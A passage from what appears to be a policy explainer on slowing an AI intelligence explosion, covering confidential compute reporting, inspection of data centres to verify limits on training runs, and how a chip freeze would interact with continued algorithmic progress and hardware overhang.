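The reports would interfere little with useful research, but they would contain commercial secrets. Governments could collect them in confidence, and the paper also suggests combining the figures for the whole industry. Combined figures protect companies' secrets but can hide a large change at one company. If five equally large developers each give agents 10% of their compute and one of them raises this to 60%, the industry average rises only to 20%. A confidential report on each company would be much more useful to a government that wanted to intervene.

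### Inspecting data centres in other countries

An international agreement would need a way to check that no country was secretly training a larger model than it had promised. Countries could declare their large data centres and let inspectors count the chips. An inspector could then rule out some training runs without seeing any code. Even at top speed, 10,000 H100s can perform only about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, so a smaller site could not complete a 10^26-operation run in that time.

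But leading developers have far more chips than this, and counting the chips doesn't reveal how they are being used. Inspectors who could read the computing jobs would learn trade secrets and perhaps military ones. They might instead measure the constant exchange of updates between chips that training requires, which could help them tell training from serving customers without reading the data.

Verification would probably not distinguish research agents from customer services, because both use inference compute. It therefore suits a limit on large training runs much better than a limit on the share of compute that research agents use. It would also become less reliable as algorithms improved, because a country would need fewer hidden chips to train a dangerous model.

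Inspections would hardly interfere with useful research, though the limit they enforced might. The larger obstacle is getting countries to agree. The United States is tightening its controls on China's access to chips, and China could reasonably suspect that American inspectors would use what they learned to improve those controls. Countries that rent computing power to both sides would also have to join, or developers could move their runs there.

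### If software progress continued without new chips

Suppose governments agreed to a complete freeze on new chips and it worked, but algorithms kept improving. The time gained would depend on how much of the growth in AI labour comes from software.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses growth rates for AI labour of tenfold a year from efficiency and 2.5-fold from additional compute. At those rates, AI labour would grow a thousandfold in about 2.1 years, or three years if compute were frozen, so a freeze would delay that growth by about ten months. With Tadepalli's estimate of 2.5-fold a year from efficiency, the same growth would take about 3.8 years without a freeze and 7.5 years with one, a delay of nearly four years. On either estimate, the delay would be longer if software progress needs new chips for experiments.

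A freeze would also stop the slower feedback loops through chip purchases, chip design and factories. Governments could enforce it at many points because so many suppliers are involved. If the number of large clusters stopped growing, governments would also have time to locate them all, which they would need to do if they ever wanted to switch some off.

The freeze would have to apply to making chips as well as using them. If factories kept producing chips and the total stock grew 2.5-fold a year, more than six times as much compute would be available when a two-year freeze ended. Developers would also have two years of algorithmic improvements to run on it. The freeze would then have created the hardware overhang that Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared.
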